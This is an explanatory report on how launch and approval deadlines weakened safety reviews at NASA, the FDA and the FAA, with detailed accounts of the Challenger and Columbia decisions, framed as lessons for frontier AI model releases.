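# Schedule Pressure and Safety Review in Spaceflight, Drug Approval and Aviation, and the Lessons for AI Releases

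## How deadlines weaken a safety review

Schedule pressure is pressure to meet a date or a rate of output, when it reaches the people who judge whether something is safe. A safety review is the set of tests, analyses and meetings that a product must pass before it is launched, certified, approved or released. Investigators have counted schedule pressure among the causes of the loss of the Space Shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Critics have made a similar charge against the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) deadlines for reviewing new drugs, and the same question arises about the tests of Boeing's Starliner capsule. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, now face a version of this pressure as they test a model for dangerous abilities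 in the time left before its release, while competitors prepare their own releases.

### Who clears a launch, an aircraft and a drug

A company that flies astronauts to the International Space Station for NASA must first certify that its own rocket and capsule are ready. Under NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2021), agency staff then check the evidence for that claim, and two boards review it in turn, one for the crew program and one for the agency as a whole. Each meeting ends with a poll of the members on readiness. The chair must consider the poll but makes the decision, and the head of NASA's space operations directorate gives final approval. NASA's technical authorities must formally agree to any remaining safety risk. They are engineering, safety and medical officials who work outside the program's chain of command and whose funding the program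 cannot use as leverage. The astronauts or their representatives must also consent. Anyone in the program may file a formal dissent and appeal it as far as the NASA Administrator. A flight can get a "go" while some work is still open. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Readiness Polls Go to Proceed Toward April Launch* (2026) reports that the board for Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon, did this on 12 March 2026, when it polled "go" for a launch attempt on 1 April.

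A new airliner needs a type certificate, which is the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of its design. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. The manufacturer applies, and the FAA sets the rules that the design must meet, including special conditions for novel features and any exemptions. The manufacturer then proposes tests and analyses to demonstrate compliance, and the FAA agrees to these along with a schedule and milestones. Inspections, ground tests and flight tests follow. A final FAA board checks that the manufacturer has satisfied every requirement, and the agency issues or withholds the certificate. In practice, the manufacturer's own employees make many of the findings on the FAA's behalf. Production requires a separate certificate, and each aircraft needs an airworthiness approval. Under the federal rules in the eCFR, this approval certifies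 that the aircraft conforms to the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation, though the design itself may have a flaw.

A company must prove to the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective. It tests the drug on animals and then in three phases of human trials, the last usually with several hundred to about 3,000 people. According to FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, the agency's physicians, statisticians and chemists examine the company's data rather than test the drug themselves. They write evaluations for their team leaders and directors, who judge whether the benefits outweigh the known risks. The FDA sometimes consults outside experts and generally follows their advice, though it doesn't have to. It then approves the drug or sends a complete response letter explaining the deficiencies. The company can correct them, ask for a hearing or withdraw. Companies pay fees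 toward the cost of review, and in return the FDA accepts target review times of six months for a priority drug and ten for an ordinary one.

In each of these procedures, the developer must show that the capsule, aircraft or drug is safe, so nobody should have to prove that it is dangerous in order to stop it.

### Five ways a date weakens a review

Most obviously, a tight deadline leaves reviewers less time for each question. The FDA's Commissioner's National Priority Voucher program offered selected drugs a review in one to two months. Peter Stein, a former head of the agency's Office of New Drugs, called that timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, a conference report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. This is an expert's judgement about how much a reviewer can do in eight weeks, and does not by itself show that a dangerous drug was approved.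 The program may not last. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, reported that the FDA had awarded no new vouchers since its commissioner left in May, although the health department maintains that the pilot continues.

Managers can also save time by cutting the number or size of the tests. NASA managers recorded this approach in 2002, when the agency was trying to launch a section of the Space Station by 19 February 2004. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) reproduces the charts that program managers showed the NASA Administrator that December. One lists "Reduce testing scope" among the options for holding the date, alongside extra shifts and weekend work. Another counts a reduction in structural inspection requirements among the steps that had recovered lost time. The Board did not trace the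 loss of Columbia to either measure.

The same charts list work done in parallel, such as leak checks alongside the final closing up of hardware. Each test may be as thorough as before, but engineers lose the chance to learn from one result before they start the next job, and if a test fails late, they have to undo finished work when they have the least time to do it. The same problem can arise between flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that when flights come in rapid succession, there is no assurance that engineers will identify and deal with a problem on one before the next takes off.

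Schedule pressure may also weaken the safety requirements, even when no tests are cut. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, described how engineers who cannot keep up with a launch schedule alter their criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments", so that they can still certify flights in time. Requirements can also be set aside openly through a waiver, a formal decision to go ahead although a safety requirement has not been met. By 2003 the Shuttle had 4,222 critical items whose failure would destroy the vehicle and its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than 36 percent of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The count alone is poor evidence of schedule pressure, since NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a part. A waiver with a stated reason and a risk evaluation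 is a legitimate tool, but it stops being legitimate when renewal becomes routine and the people in charge lose track of it. Before the Challenger accident, a project manager waived a launch constraint on the booster seals for six flights in a row, and the commission found that the senior officials in the readiness review did not know the constraint existed.

Finally, a deadline can reverse the burden of proof. Once everyone expects a launch on a certain day, going ahead becomes the default, and anyone with doubts has to produce evidence against it. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, which a piece of foam had struck. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove a danger without the images that could have proved it. In the Board's words, NASA "inverted this burden of proof". It had done the same on the eve of the Challenger launch, when it required a contractor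 to prove that launching was unsafe. The reversal makes every other shortcut more dangerous, because a skipped test can't reveal a danger, and the lack of evidence is then treated as a reason to go ahead.

### A squeezed review in numbers

Suppose a company plans a 120-day build followed by a 30-day review, with the launch fixed for day 150. If the build runs 20 days late and the launch date does not move, the reviewers have only 10 days left.

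Suppose also that the product has one hidden fault, and that the reviewers find it within *t* days with probability

P(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*t*/60).

With no deadline, the reviewers would take an average of 60 days to find the fault. They have a 39% chance of finding it within 30 days and a 15% chance within 10 days.

| Delay in the build | Days left for review | Chance of finding the fault | Chance of missing it |
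|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 30 | 39% | 61% |
| 10 days | 20 | 28% | 72% |
| 20 days | 10 | 15% | 85% |
| 25 days | 5 | 8% | 92% |

Because the builders overran by a sixth, the reviewers lost 20 days, two thirds of their time. The chance that the people on board fly with the fault therefore rises from 61% to 85%, a relative increase of about 40%. Delaying the launch by 20 days would restore the original odds. To get the same odds without a delay, the reviewers would have to work three times as fast.

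These figures are illustrative and don't come from a real launch or drug. Some of the model's omissions make the squeeze look worse than it would be. For instance, FAA and FDA staff deal with an applicant long before the final application is complete. Other omissions make it look milder. Many tests have a fixed length, so a 15-day test has to be dropped if only 10 days remain. A build often runs late because something has gone wrong in it, so the products that most need a long review will tend to get the shortest ones. The formula also assigns no probability to what managers do once they hear of the fault.

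### Causes that resemble schedule pressure

In the model, a deadline shortens *t*, while a lack of staff lengthens the 60 days. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes an agency still short-handed in November 2026 after a mass departure of staff the year before. Without a deadline, an understaffed regulator falls behind and applicants wait, but with one it has to skimp on the review. An extension immediately helps the reviewer working on an urgent file, but if the agency has too few reviewers for the applications it receives, extensions only lengthen the queue.

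Regulatory capture, or industry influence over a regulator, can affect whether anyone looks for a fault or what happens after one is found. It differs from schedule pressure, since a captured regulator might approve a bad design with a year to spare, and an independent one can still run out of time. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, lists both among the causes of the crashes: "production pressures" at Boeing and regulatory capture at the FAA. The two are hard to separate in that case, because when a manufacturer's employees make findings for the regulator, the manufacturer's deadlines directly affect people doing the regulator's work.

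Normalization of deviance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the gradual acceptance of a departure from the design as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. After many flights on which foam came off the Shuttle's fuel tank and the Shuttle returned safely, managers stopped treating foam loss as a threat. Years earlier, Feynman had objected to the same reasoning about the eroded seals on Challenger's boosters. He argued that the designers had not expected any erosion, so erosion was a clue that something was wrong, and earlier safe flights did not change that. Normalization of deviance can happen without a deadline, but a tight schedule encourages it by giving managers a reason to accept the first departure and then producing a quick run of successful flights that seem to show the departure is safe.

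These causes often occur together because they have a common origin, usually money. Over the decade before the loss of Columbia, the Shuttle program's budget lost 40 percent of its purchasing power. NASA cut the workforce and handed some of its safety oversight to contractors. In 2001, with the Space Station over budget and late, the agency staked its credibility with the White House and Congress on the February 2004 date. Because the shortages, the dependence on contractors and the fixed deadline all followed from the same budget, it is difficult to say how much harm the deadline did alone. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had the internal charts, but it wrote only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. A record that a particular test was cut or a particular decision changed to meet a date is much better evidence than a tight schedule followed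 by an accident.

### The case for deadlines

Delay can also cause deaths. If a hypothetical drug would prevent 1,200 deaths a year, the four extra months of an ordinary review, compared with a priority review, would lead to 400 deaths that no accident board would investigate. This argument has been most persuasive for fatal diseases. Many HIV drugs reached patients through accelerated approval, which lets the FDA act on an early sign that a drug is likely to work, such as a drop in the amount of virus in the blood. The company must then confirm the benefit. Waiting can add risk in spaceflight too. In late 2002, a Shuttle delay would have kept a Space Station crew in orbit beyond the 180-day limit that flight surgeons and the astronaut office had agreed on.

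A deadline can also speed up a reviewer who is too slow. The public blames a regulator for approving a drug that kills people but seldom notices when a drug arrives a year late, so a cautious official always has a reason to ask for another study. The Columbia investigators called schedules "essential tools" and thought an aggressive one was often a sign of a healthy institution. They asked NASA to keep its deadlines but re-examine them regularly, so that managers would recognize any risk they were taking on to meet them.

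How much a deadline weakens a safety review depends largely on what counts as meeting it. The FDA can meet its target date by either approving a drug or turning it down in a complete response letter, while NASA can meet a launch date only by launching.

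## The Challenger launch decision, 1982 to 1986

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, traced the loss to the seals in a joint of the right-hand booster rocket. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters had advised NASA not to go ahead, but their managers reversed that advice after NASA officials objected. To explain the reversal, the Commission examined the history of the joint and NASA's attempt, from 1982, to fly the Shuttle more often.

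### A flight rate beyond NASA's means

NASA promoted the Shuttle as a routine and economical way into space. In July 1982, on the day the Shuttle's test flights ended, President Reagan made it the main launch vehicle for military and civilian government missions. Flying more often lowered the cost of each flight, so NASA put heavy emphasis on the schedule. An early plan called for a mission every week. By 1985 NASA had lowered its goal to 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew only nine in 1985, and the Rogers Commission doubted that it could have managed the 15 planned for 1986.

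NASA was short of nearly everything it needed to fly more often. Its two simulators could train crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year. At Kennedy Space Center in Florida, overtime reached almost 28 percent in some directorates, and many contract employees worked 72 hours a week or more. Fatigue contributed to a serious incident on 6 January 1986, when a Shuttle lost liquid oxygen less than five minutes before its planned lift-off. Only 32,000 of the 50,000 spare parts it needed had arrived, so technicians took parts from one orbiter to use in another. Challenger required about 300 parts before its last flight, and 45 of them came from other orbiters. Customers added to the work by changing their plans. When one satellite owner asked for a later launch, NASA had to make major changes to the payloads of four flights.

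These figures show strain, but they do not explain the accident. The Commission found no evidence that anything on the Shuttle other than the booster joint, including the borrowed parts, contributed to the failure.

Better evidence that a date changed a safety decision comes from Centaur, a liquid-fuelled rocket stage that the Shuttle was to carry into orbit. NASA planned to use it in May 1986 to send two probes to Jupiter, and missing the launch would have meant waiting a year for the planets to line up again. According to the Commission, NASA had already granted several safety waivers for Centaur. In the rush to launch, it also left out improvements that it planned for a later military version. After the Challenger accident, it set aside more than $75 million for operational and safety improvements to the two Centaur stages.

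The pace also affected Challenger's own review. NASA held the readiness review for its last flight on 15 January, while the previous mission, 61-C, was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors finished examining 61-C's boosters and found that hot gas had eroded a seal in one of the joints. The finding came too late for the formal review, but it reached the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, in time for a local review the day before Challenger's launch. Similar erosion had not stopped earlier flights, so this finding might not have stopped Challenger either. But it was relevant to a launch in freezing weather, because 61-C's joints had been at 58°F at lift-off, the coldest in a year.

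### The booster joint and its waivers

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. At the "field joints", which workers assembled at the launch site, the rim of one segment fitted into a groove in the next. Two rubber O-rings ran around each joint to keep hot gas in, with putty to shield them from the heat. When the motor ignited, the rising pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap and seal it, with the second ring as a backup.

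Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected the pressure to close the joint more tightly. A 1977 test showed that the metal bent the other way, so the gap widened just as the ring had to fill it, and the second ring could lose contact altogether. Engineers at Marshall objected to the design, and in a January 1979 memo they called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". Thiokol disputed the measurements and kept the design. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring was not a dependable backup, and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the Shuttle.

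NASA's rules required a backup for such a part, so the joint needed a waiver. An official at headquarters signed one on 28 March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. According to the Commission, two Shuttle managers later said NASA had approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead, but the official who signed it denied any connection. If the managers were right, then almost three years before the accident NASA waived the requirement for a backup seal to meet a launch date.

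By then, inspectors had already found that hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring on the second Shuttle mission, in November 1981. Thiokol and NASA calculated how much rubber a ring could lose and still seal, and they accepted damage within that limit. In 1984 they raised the pressure of a preflight leak test on the joints. The higher pressure could blow holes in the putty that gave hot gas a path to the rings. The field joints had only one ring problem in the first nine flights, but after the change, problems appeared on more than half the missions. Both organizations knew that the test could cause the damage, but they kept the higher pressure because a weaker test might pass a faulty seal.

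On a flight in April 1985, the first O-ring in the joint between a booster and its exhaust nozzle never sealed. It lost 0.171 inches of rubber, against a predicted maximum of 0.070, and hot gas then damaged the second ring. In July Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, placed a launch constraint on the Shuttle. Under Marshall's rules, this blocked launches until engineers either fixed the problem or gave sufficient reason to believe it would not recur. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

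Mulloy told the Commission that the constraint required him to present the latest evidence at each readiness review, to check that the damage was still within past experience. The Commission could not find the constraint or its waivers in any of the briefing documents for those reviews. The constraint applied to the nozzle joint, but a field joint failed on Challenger, so enforcing the constraint would have saved Challenger only by grounding the whole fleet. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why Mulloy had not placed a constraint on the field joints too, since a bad prediction for one joint cast doubt on the prediction for the other. He answered that a low-pressure leak test had probably missed a faulty ring in the nozzle, and that the field joints already had the stronger test.

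In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for a long time. Thiokol proposed closing the one behind the launch constraint, although its engineers were still looking for a repair. When Rogers later asked why, the engineer Brian Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he had rejected the proposal, but the staff who ran the tracking system marked the problem closed on 23 January, five days before the launch, which removed the constraint from the record.

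In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer working on the seals, warned his vice president that a field-joint failure could kill the crew. His colleague Robert Ebeling thought the company should stop shipping motors until it had a fix, though he admitted that he had not told the right people. In August, however, Thiokol and Marshall managers told NASA headquarters that the lack of a good second seal was critical, but that the Shuttle could safely keep flying if the joints met certain conditions.

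### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

NASA called off a launch on 27 January because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected temperatures in the low 20s Fahrenheit overnight. At Thiokol's plant in Utah, engineers worried that the cold would make the rubber rings too stiff to follow the metal as the joint opened. In their tests the year before, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the moving metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not recovered after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. In flight, the second ring had less than a fifth of a second to seal reliably.

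According to testimony to the Commission, Thiokol suggested in a first call at 5:45 pm Eastern time that NASA wait until noon or the afternoon of the next day before launching. Judson Lovingood, the deputy Shuttle manager at Marshall, understood this as a recommendation to delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought the engineers were only raising questions. They arranged a larger call so that more people could see the data.

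That call began at about 8:45 pm and linked Utah, Marshall and Kennedy. Thiokol's engineers went through their charts on the history of the seals. The worst leak past a first ring had occurred in January 1985, on the coldest flight so far, when the rings were at 53°F. Someone objected that another flight had leaked at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the soot from the cold flight was much worse, but he could not quantify his concern when asked. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then gave the company's conclusion that NASA should not launch with the rings below 53°F.

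Mulloy turned to Joseph Kilminster, who ran the booster program at Thiokol. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy argued that the data did not support a limit of 53°F. At some point in the evening, he also complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a flight, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April. He doubted that anyone outside Kennedy had heard that remark.

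At about 10:30 pm Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, but they took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw that they were not persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said that they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager then made the decision without the engineers. They reasoned that a ring could survive three times the worst erosion yet seen, and that the second ring would seal if the first did not, although NASA had officially stopped relying on the second ring three years earlier.

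When the call resumed at about 11 pm, Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at Kennedy, kept arguing for a delay after the call. Around 11:30 pm Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the whole Shuttle program, about rough seas where ships were to recover the boosters, but they did not mention the seals. Mulloy testified that the question belonged at his level because launching would not break any written launch rule. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning with its booster joints at about 31°F.

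Thiokol's witnesses said the burden of proof had been reversed. Boisjoly quoted a colleague who said it had been "up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that a launch was unsafe. Lund, who had changed his vote, agreed. He said Marshall had always made Thiokol defend its readiness to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not. He recognized the change only several days later. Mason, however, testified that Marshall's comments had made little difference to him, and Hardy thought the discussion was much like those before other flights.

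A separate dispute the next morning supports Lund's account. Ice had formed on the launch tower overnight, and Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe launch because it did not know where the ice would go. NASA's engineers calculated that falling ice would miss the vehicle, and Aldrich went ahead. The Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and concluded that the ice did not cause the accident. But it also found that NASA appeared to be making Rockwell prove that the launch was unsafe, the same demand Lund said he had faced about twelve hours earlier.

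Thiokol's engineers could have made a stronger case with records that NASA and Thiokol already held. The people on the call compared only the flights with damaged seals, and these had taken place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, without an obvious pattern. The pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included. By the Commission's count, heat had damaged seals on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been

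C(7,4) / C(24,4) = 35 / 10,626,

or about 1 in 300. Without the late result from mission 61-C it would have been about 1 in 90. The exact odds depend on where one draws the line between warm and cold, and some of the flights had other differences, such as the pressure of the leak test. Still, this was the kind of number that Boisjoly lacked when NASA asked him to quantify his concern. Most of the data had been available for a year, so a late deadline alone cannot account for the missing analysis.

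### How far the schedule explains the launch

After the accident, there were rumours that someone outside NASA had pressed for a launch before Reagan's State of the Union address, due that evening. The Commission questioned everyone with a key role in the decision under oath, and found no outside pressure and no plan for a broadcast from orbit during the speech. But NASA had put pressure on itself. The Commission wrote that the agency's commitments to customers had created a need to launch a certain number of flights each year, and on time, which may occasionally have "obscured engineering concerns".

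The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) concluded that the drive for 24 flights a year created pressure throughout NASA and "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations". It partly blamed Congress and the administration for that pressure, since they had expected a reliable schedule at internationally competitive prices. The finding is more credible because the committee had authorized the Shuttle's funds and included itself in the criticism. The committee disagreed with the Commission about what had gone wrong. The Commission stressed that warnings had not reached senior officials, but the committee concluded that information about the joint had reached every level of Shuttle management and that the basic failure was several years of poor technical decisions. It found that NASA had enough time to redesign the joint but chose a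 27-month repair program and kept flying in the meantime.

The schedule matters most in that choice, because pressure to keep up a launch rate can make a pause for repairs seem out of the question. Feynman blamed the launch schedule for a loosening of criteria. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, he described it in the Shuttle's main engines as well as its boosters. The engines worked properly on Challenger's last flight, but NASA had weakened the rules for certifying them. To certify a part for a given running time, NASA had originally required two samples to run for twice that long without failing. When cracks appeared in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, it set the limit at 1,375 seconds, with no margin. It then argued that a crack did not count as a failure unless the blade broke.

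Feynman found an exception in the group that checked the Shuttle's flight software. It treated every error found in testing as serious, and he saw no decline in its standards, although the software had to be ready for the same launches as the boosters and engines. A demanding schedule evidently did not force every team to lower its standards, so each team's practices must partly explain whether it did.

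Diane Vaughan examined those practices in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that managers had largely followed NASA's procedures, and rejected the popular account in which they knew the launch was too dangerous and gambled to keep to the schedule. Each time a ring came back damaged, engineers and managers studied it and found a technical reason to accept it, which made the next case of damage look normal. By January 1986, Boisjoly was arguing against a position that his own company had defended at review after review, and he was relying on photographs and judgement in an organization where decisions were expected to rest on numbers. Vaughan still saw a role for schedule pressure, which she argued had become so ordinary at NASA that people no longer noticed themselves making allowances for it.

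Much of the testimony fits this account. Mulloy saw no rule that the launch would break, and Hardy would have accepted a refusal from Thiokol. The managers had also postponed a launch for wind that same day, so they were willing to lose time for a hazard they recognized. Thiokol first suggested waiting only a few hours. Its stricter limit, set at the temperature of the coldest previous flight, would not have stopped any of the 24 earlier flights. Managers would therefore have gained very little by knowingly trading seven lives for the schedule.

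Vaughan's account is weaker on the people who never came to see the damage as normal. Marshall's engineers had objected to the joint since 1977, and Boisjoly warned about it explicitly in July 1985. Normalization of deviance can explain why managers found these warnings unconvincing, but not why the managers' view prevailed. Explaining that requires looking at Thiokol's dependence on its customer. The Commission concluded that Thiokol reversed its advice at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". The pressure on Thiokol was more commercial than schedule-driven, though the customer wanted to launch the next morning.

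On this evidence, schedule pressure probably did more harm between 1982 and 1985, when it helped keep the Shuttle flying with a joint NASA knew was faulty, than on the night before the launch. The main evidence that it decided the vote in Utah is Mulloy's remark about April, which the people in Utah may not have heard.

### Changes before the Shuttle flew again

No safety engineer took part in the teleconference, because nobody had thought to invite one. The Commission found that NASA had cut its safety staff at Marshall while the flight rate rose, believing that a routine vehicle needed less checking. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety across the agency, but only two of his staff worked on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, one for a quarter of the time and the other for a tenth. Safety offices at Marshall and Kennedy reported to the managers whose work they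 were supposed to check. The Commission called for a strong central safety authority and a panel for day-to-day flight safety.

In July 1986 NASA set up a headquarters safety office under an associate administrator who reported directly to the head of the agency. Safety staff could then take concerns to the agency's leadership without going through the Shuttle program. The change did not guarantee that the office would have enough people or technical knowledge to challenge an engineering judgement, and budget cuts weakened the arrangement in the 1990s.

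NASA also had to match the flight rate to its resources. The Commission wanted schedules based on what the agency could do "safely and well", not on what it could achieve with maximum effort. NASA moved the next launch beyond June 1987, and the House committee welcomed the decision because it took unnecessary pressure off the people preparing the hardware. The Shuttle flew again on 29 September 1988. Each field joint now had a third O-ring, a metal lip to stop the joint from opening, and heaters to keep the seals warm.

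The third remedy reduced the demand for flights. In August 1986 Reagan announced that NASA would stop launching private satellites, apart from a few that needed the Shuttle or served national security or foreign policy. Commercial customers moved to other rockets, and NASA no longer had to rearrange its missions to suit them or compete for their business on price and punctuality. The decision removed a source of schedule pressure that a safety office would otherwise have had to resist each time it arose. NASA flew two Shuttle missions in 1988, five in 1989 and six in 1990, and never again matched the nine it flew in 1985.

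## The loss of Columbia and the Space Station deadline, 2001 to 2006

On 1 February 2003 the Space Shuttle Columbia broke apart during re-entry, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck the left wing 82 seconds after launch, and hot gas entered the wing through the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blames NASA's organization and culture as much as the foam. The Board concluded that schedule pressure and a silent safety program, both seen in the Challenger accident, had returned to NASA.

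### How the protections after Challenger weakened

After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission wanted NASA's new headquarters safety office to have direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency, but NASA did not grant it. Each field center kept its own safety organization, which reported to the center's director and got most of its money from the programs it was supposed to check. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, concluded that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization" and called for central funding. NASA had still not introduced it when Columbia was lost.

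The Shuttle program's budget then shrank. In 1991, less than three years after the Shuttle returned to flight, NASA set out to cut the program's costs by three to five percent a year, partly because of a perception that it had overreacted to the Rogers Commission by adding too many layers of inspection. The Shuttle workforce fell 42 percent, from 30,091 people in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. NASA's own staff on the program fell by 55 percent overall, and from 120 to 12 at headquarters.

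In 1995 a committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system". It advised NASA to hand Shuttle operations to a single company and reduce its safety staff. The agency's outside safety panel thought this suggested complacency. José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, warned President Clinton that NASA was ending the practice of having government and contractor teams check each other's work. NASA went ahead in 1996 with a contract that rewarded the company for, among other things, launching on time, provided it had first met a series of safety conditions. The agency also dropped tens of thousands of its own mandatory inspections.

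Bryan O'Connor, who ran the Shuttle program at headquarters, resigned that year. NASA was moving control of the program back to Johnson Space Center in Houston, where it had been before Challenger, and O'Connor considered the move a safety issue. He returned in 2002 as NASA's head of safety.

It is hard to say how much harm the cuts did. A 1994 analysis called the first reductions a "healthy tightening up", and the Board found no simple answer to whether tight budgets had threatened safety. Later warnings were harder to dismiss. After two close calls on a flight in July 1999, an independent team found that the desire to cut costs was eroding NASA's management of risk. It urged the agency to make its safety staff independent overseers again, not just auditors. NASA stopped the job cuts in 2000, but the safety offices still depended on the programs for money.

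### The date for Node 2

In early 2001 the International Space Station was $4 billion over its projected budget. The new Bush administration decided to limit it to a reduced design, "U.S. Core Complete", with room for a crew of three. The last American piece would be Node 2, a module to which Europe and Japan could connect their laboratories. NASA wanted a larger station, and a task force proposed giving the agency two years to earn one by showing that it could keep to a budget and a schedule. If it failed, the station would stay at core complete.

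Sean O'Keefe, then deputy director of the White House budget office, accepted this plan in November 2001, putting NASA on probation, and told Congress that it "places the burden of proof on NASA performance". A week later President Bush nominated him to run NASA, which would make him responsible for meeting the plan's terms.

The exact date had no technical significance. The task force had recommended limiting the Shuttle to four station flights a year to save money. When planners rearranged the assembly missions to fit, the launch of Node 2 fell on 19 February 2004. Managers thought the date was realistic and assumed they could postpone it if necessary. But as NASA's credibility came to depend on meeting the date, its leaders dismissed suggestions that this would be hard. The task force itself warned in 2002 that the date carried significant risk.

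The station also made delays harder to absorb. Before it existed, NASA could launch other missions while a late one waited. The station's parts had to go up in order, so a delay to one flight pushed back those behind it. In the summer of 2002, technical problems grounded the whole fleet. By the autumn, NASA needed ten flights in less than 16 months, a rate of at least seven and a half a year, although it had limited itself to four station flights a year to save money. With one orbiter in long-term maintenance, NASA planned to modify Columbia for its first flight to the station as soon as it returned from its January 2003 mission.

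The Columbia Accident Investigation Board collected direct evidence of the resulting pressure. The Shuttle and station managers briefed O'Keefe every month, and typically more than half of their slides covered the days of margin left before Node 2. In December 2002, the managers listed cuts in testing among their ways to save time. They estimated that the launch would most probably take place between 19 March and 19 April 2004, but the official target did not move. Headquarters also sent managers a screensaver that counted down to 19 February. Employees found it amusing because they did not think anyone could meet the date, but it reminded them how much headquarters cared about it. Managers praised them for each extra day they found, and few people wanted to be the one to say that the date was impossible.

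Training suffered as well. Seven flight controllers lacked current certifications during Columbia's last mission. NASA had scheduled five of them for the next flight and three for the next three flights, which would have left them little time to recertify. The Board thought managers had either been willing to delay recertification or been too busy to notice the missed deadlines. The lapse shows that the strain was already affecting compliance with a safety requirement, though it had nothing to do with the foam.

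### The foam strike of October 2002

NASA's original specifications did not allow the fuel tank to shed foam, because parts of the orbiter's heat shield were so delicate that a thumbnail could mark them. Foam came off anyway, on at least 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had images. Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam shaped by hand near the point where the tank joined the orbiter. Whenever NASA noticed a loss from this ramp, it logged an In-Flight Anomaly, which meant that under its own rules it had to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch.

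On 7 October 2002 a piece of the bipod ramp measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches came off during a launch of Atlantis and damaged one of the boosters. NASA's photographic analysts recommended logging the loss as an anomaly. A control board under Ron Dittemore, the Shuttle program manager, instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a remedy. NASA had never handled a known loss from the ramp this way. The work was due on 5 December, after the next Shuttle launch, which was planned for 10 November. The due date then slipped until after Columbia's planned return.

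Managers discussed the foam on 31 October, at the readiness review for the November flight. Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, argued that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights and that the design of the ramp had not changed. In fact the design had changed. The headquarters safety office contributed an estimate that the next flight had a 99 percent chance of keeping its foam in that area. The estimate left out three known losses and included the right-hand ramp, which had never shed any foam in the available images. The Board later put the rate of loss at about one flight in ten. At that rate, the chance of at least one more loss on the two flights before the tank project was due to report was

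1 − 0.9² = 19%.

O'Connor questioned the argument for flying, and the review eventually described the foam as an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue". NASA did not change the tank. The November flight launched at night, and NASA got no images that could show whether the ramp had shed foam again. Because the October loss was classified only as an action, the rules did not require managers to discuss it at Columbia's readiness review, and the documents from that review do not mention it.

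Logging an anomaly would have made managers defend their reasoning again before Columbia flew, though it would not have guaranteed a repair. In 1992 NASA closed one foam anomaly two days before the next launch by accepting the risk, and it launched another mission that year with a foam anomaly still open.

### Sixteen days in orbit

Analysts noticed the strike on Columbia's wing the day after the launch on 16 January 2003. They asked for military images of the orbiter in space because none of NASA's cameras had a clear view of the impact. Engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team to estimate the damage. Their software, Crater, had been tested only with debris of up to 3 cubic inches, while the piece of foam measured about 1,200. The Boeing engineer who ran the software had used it only twice before. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick, but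 the team discounted the result because the software had overestimated damage in earlier tests. The danger also depended on exactly where the foam had hit, which the engineers could not tell without pictures.

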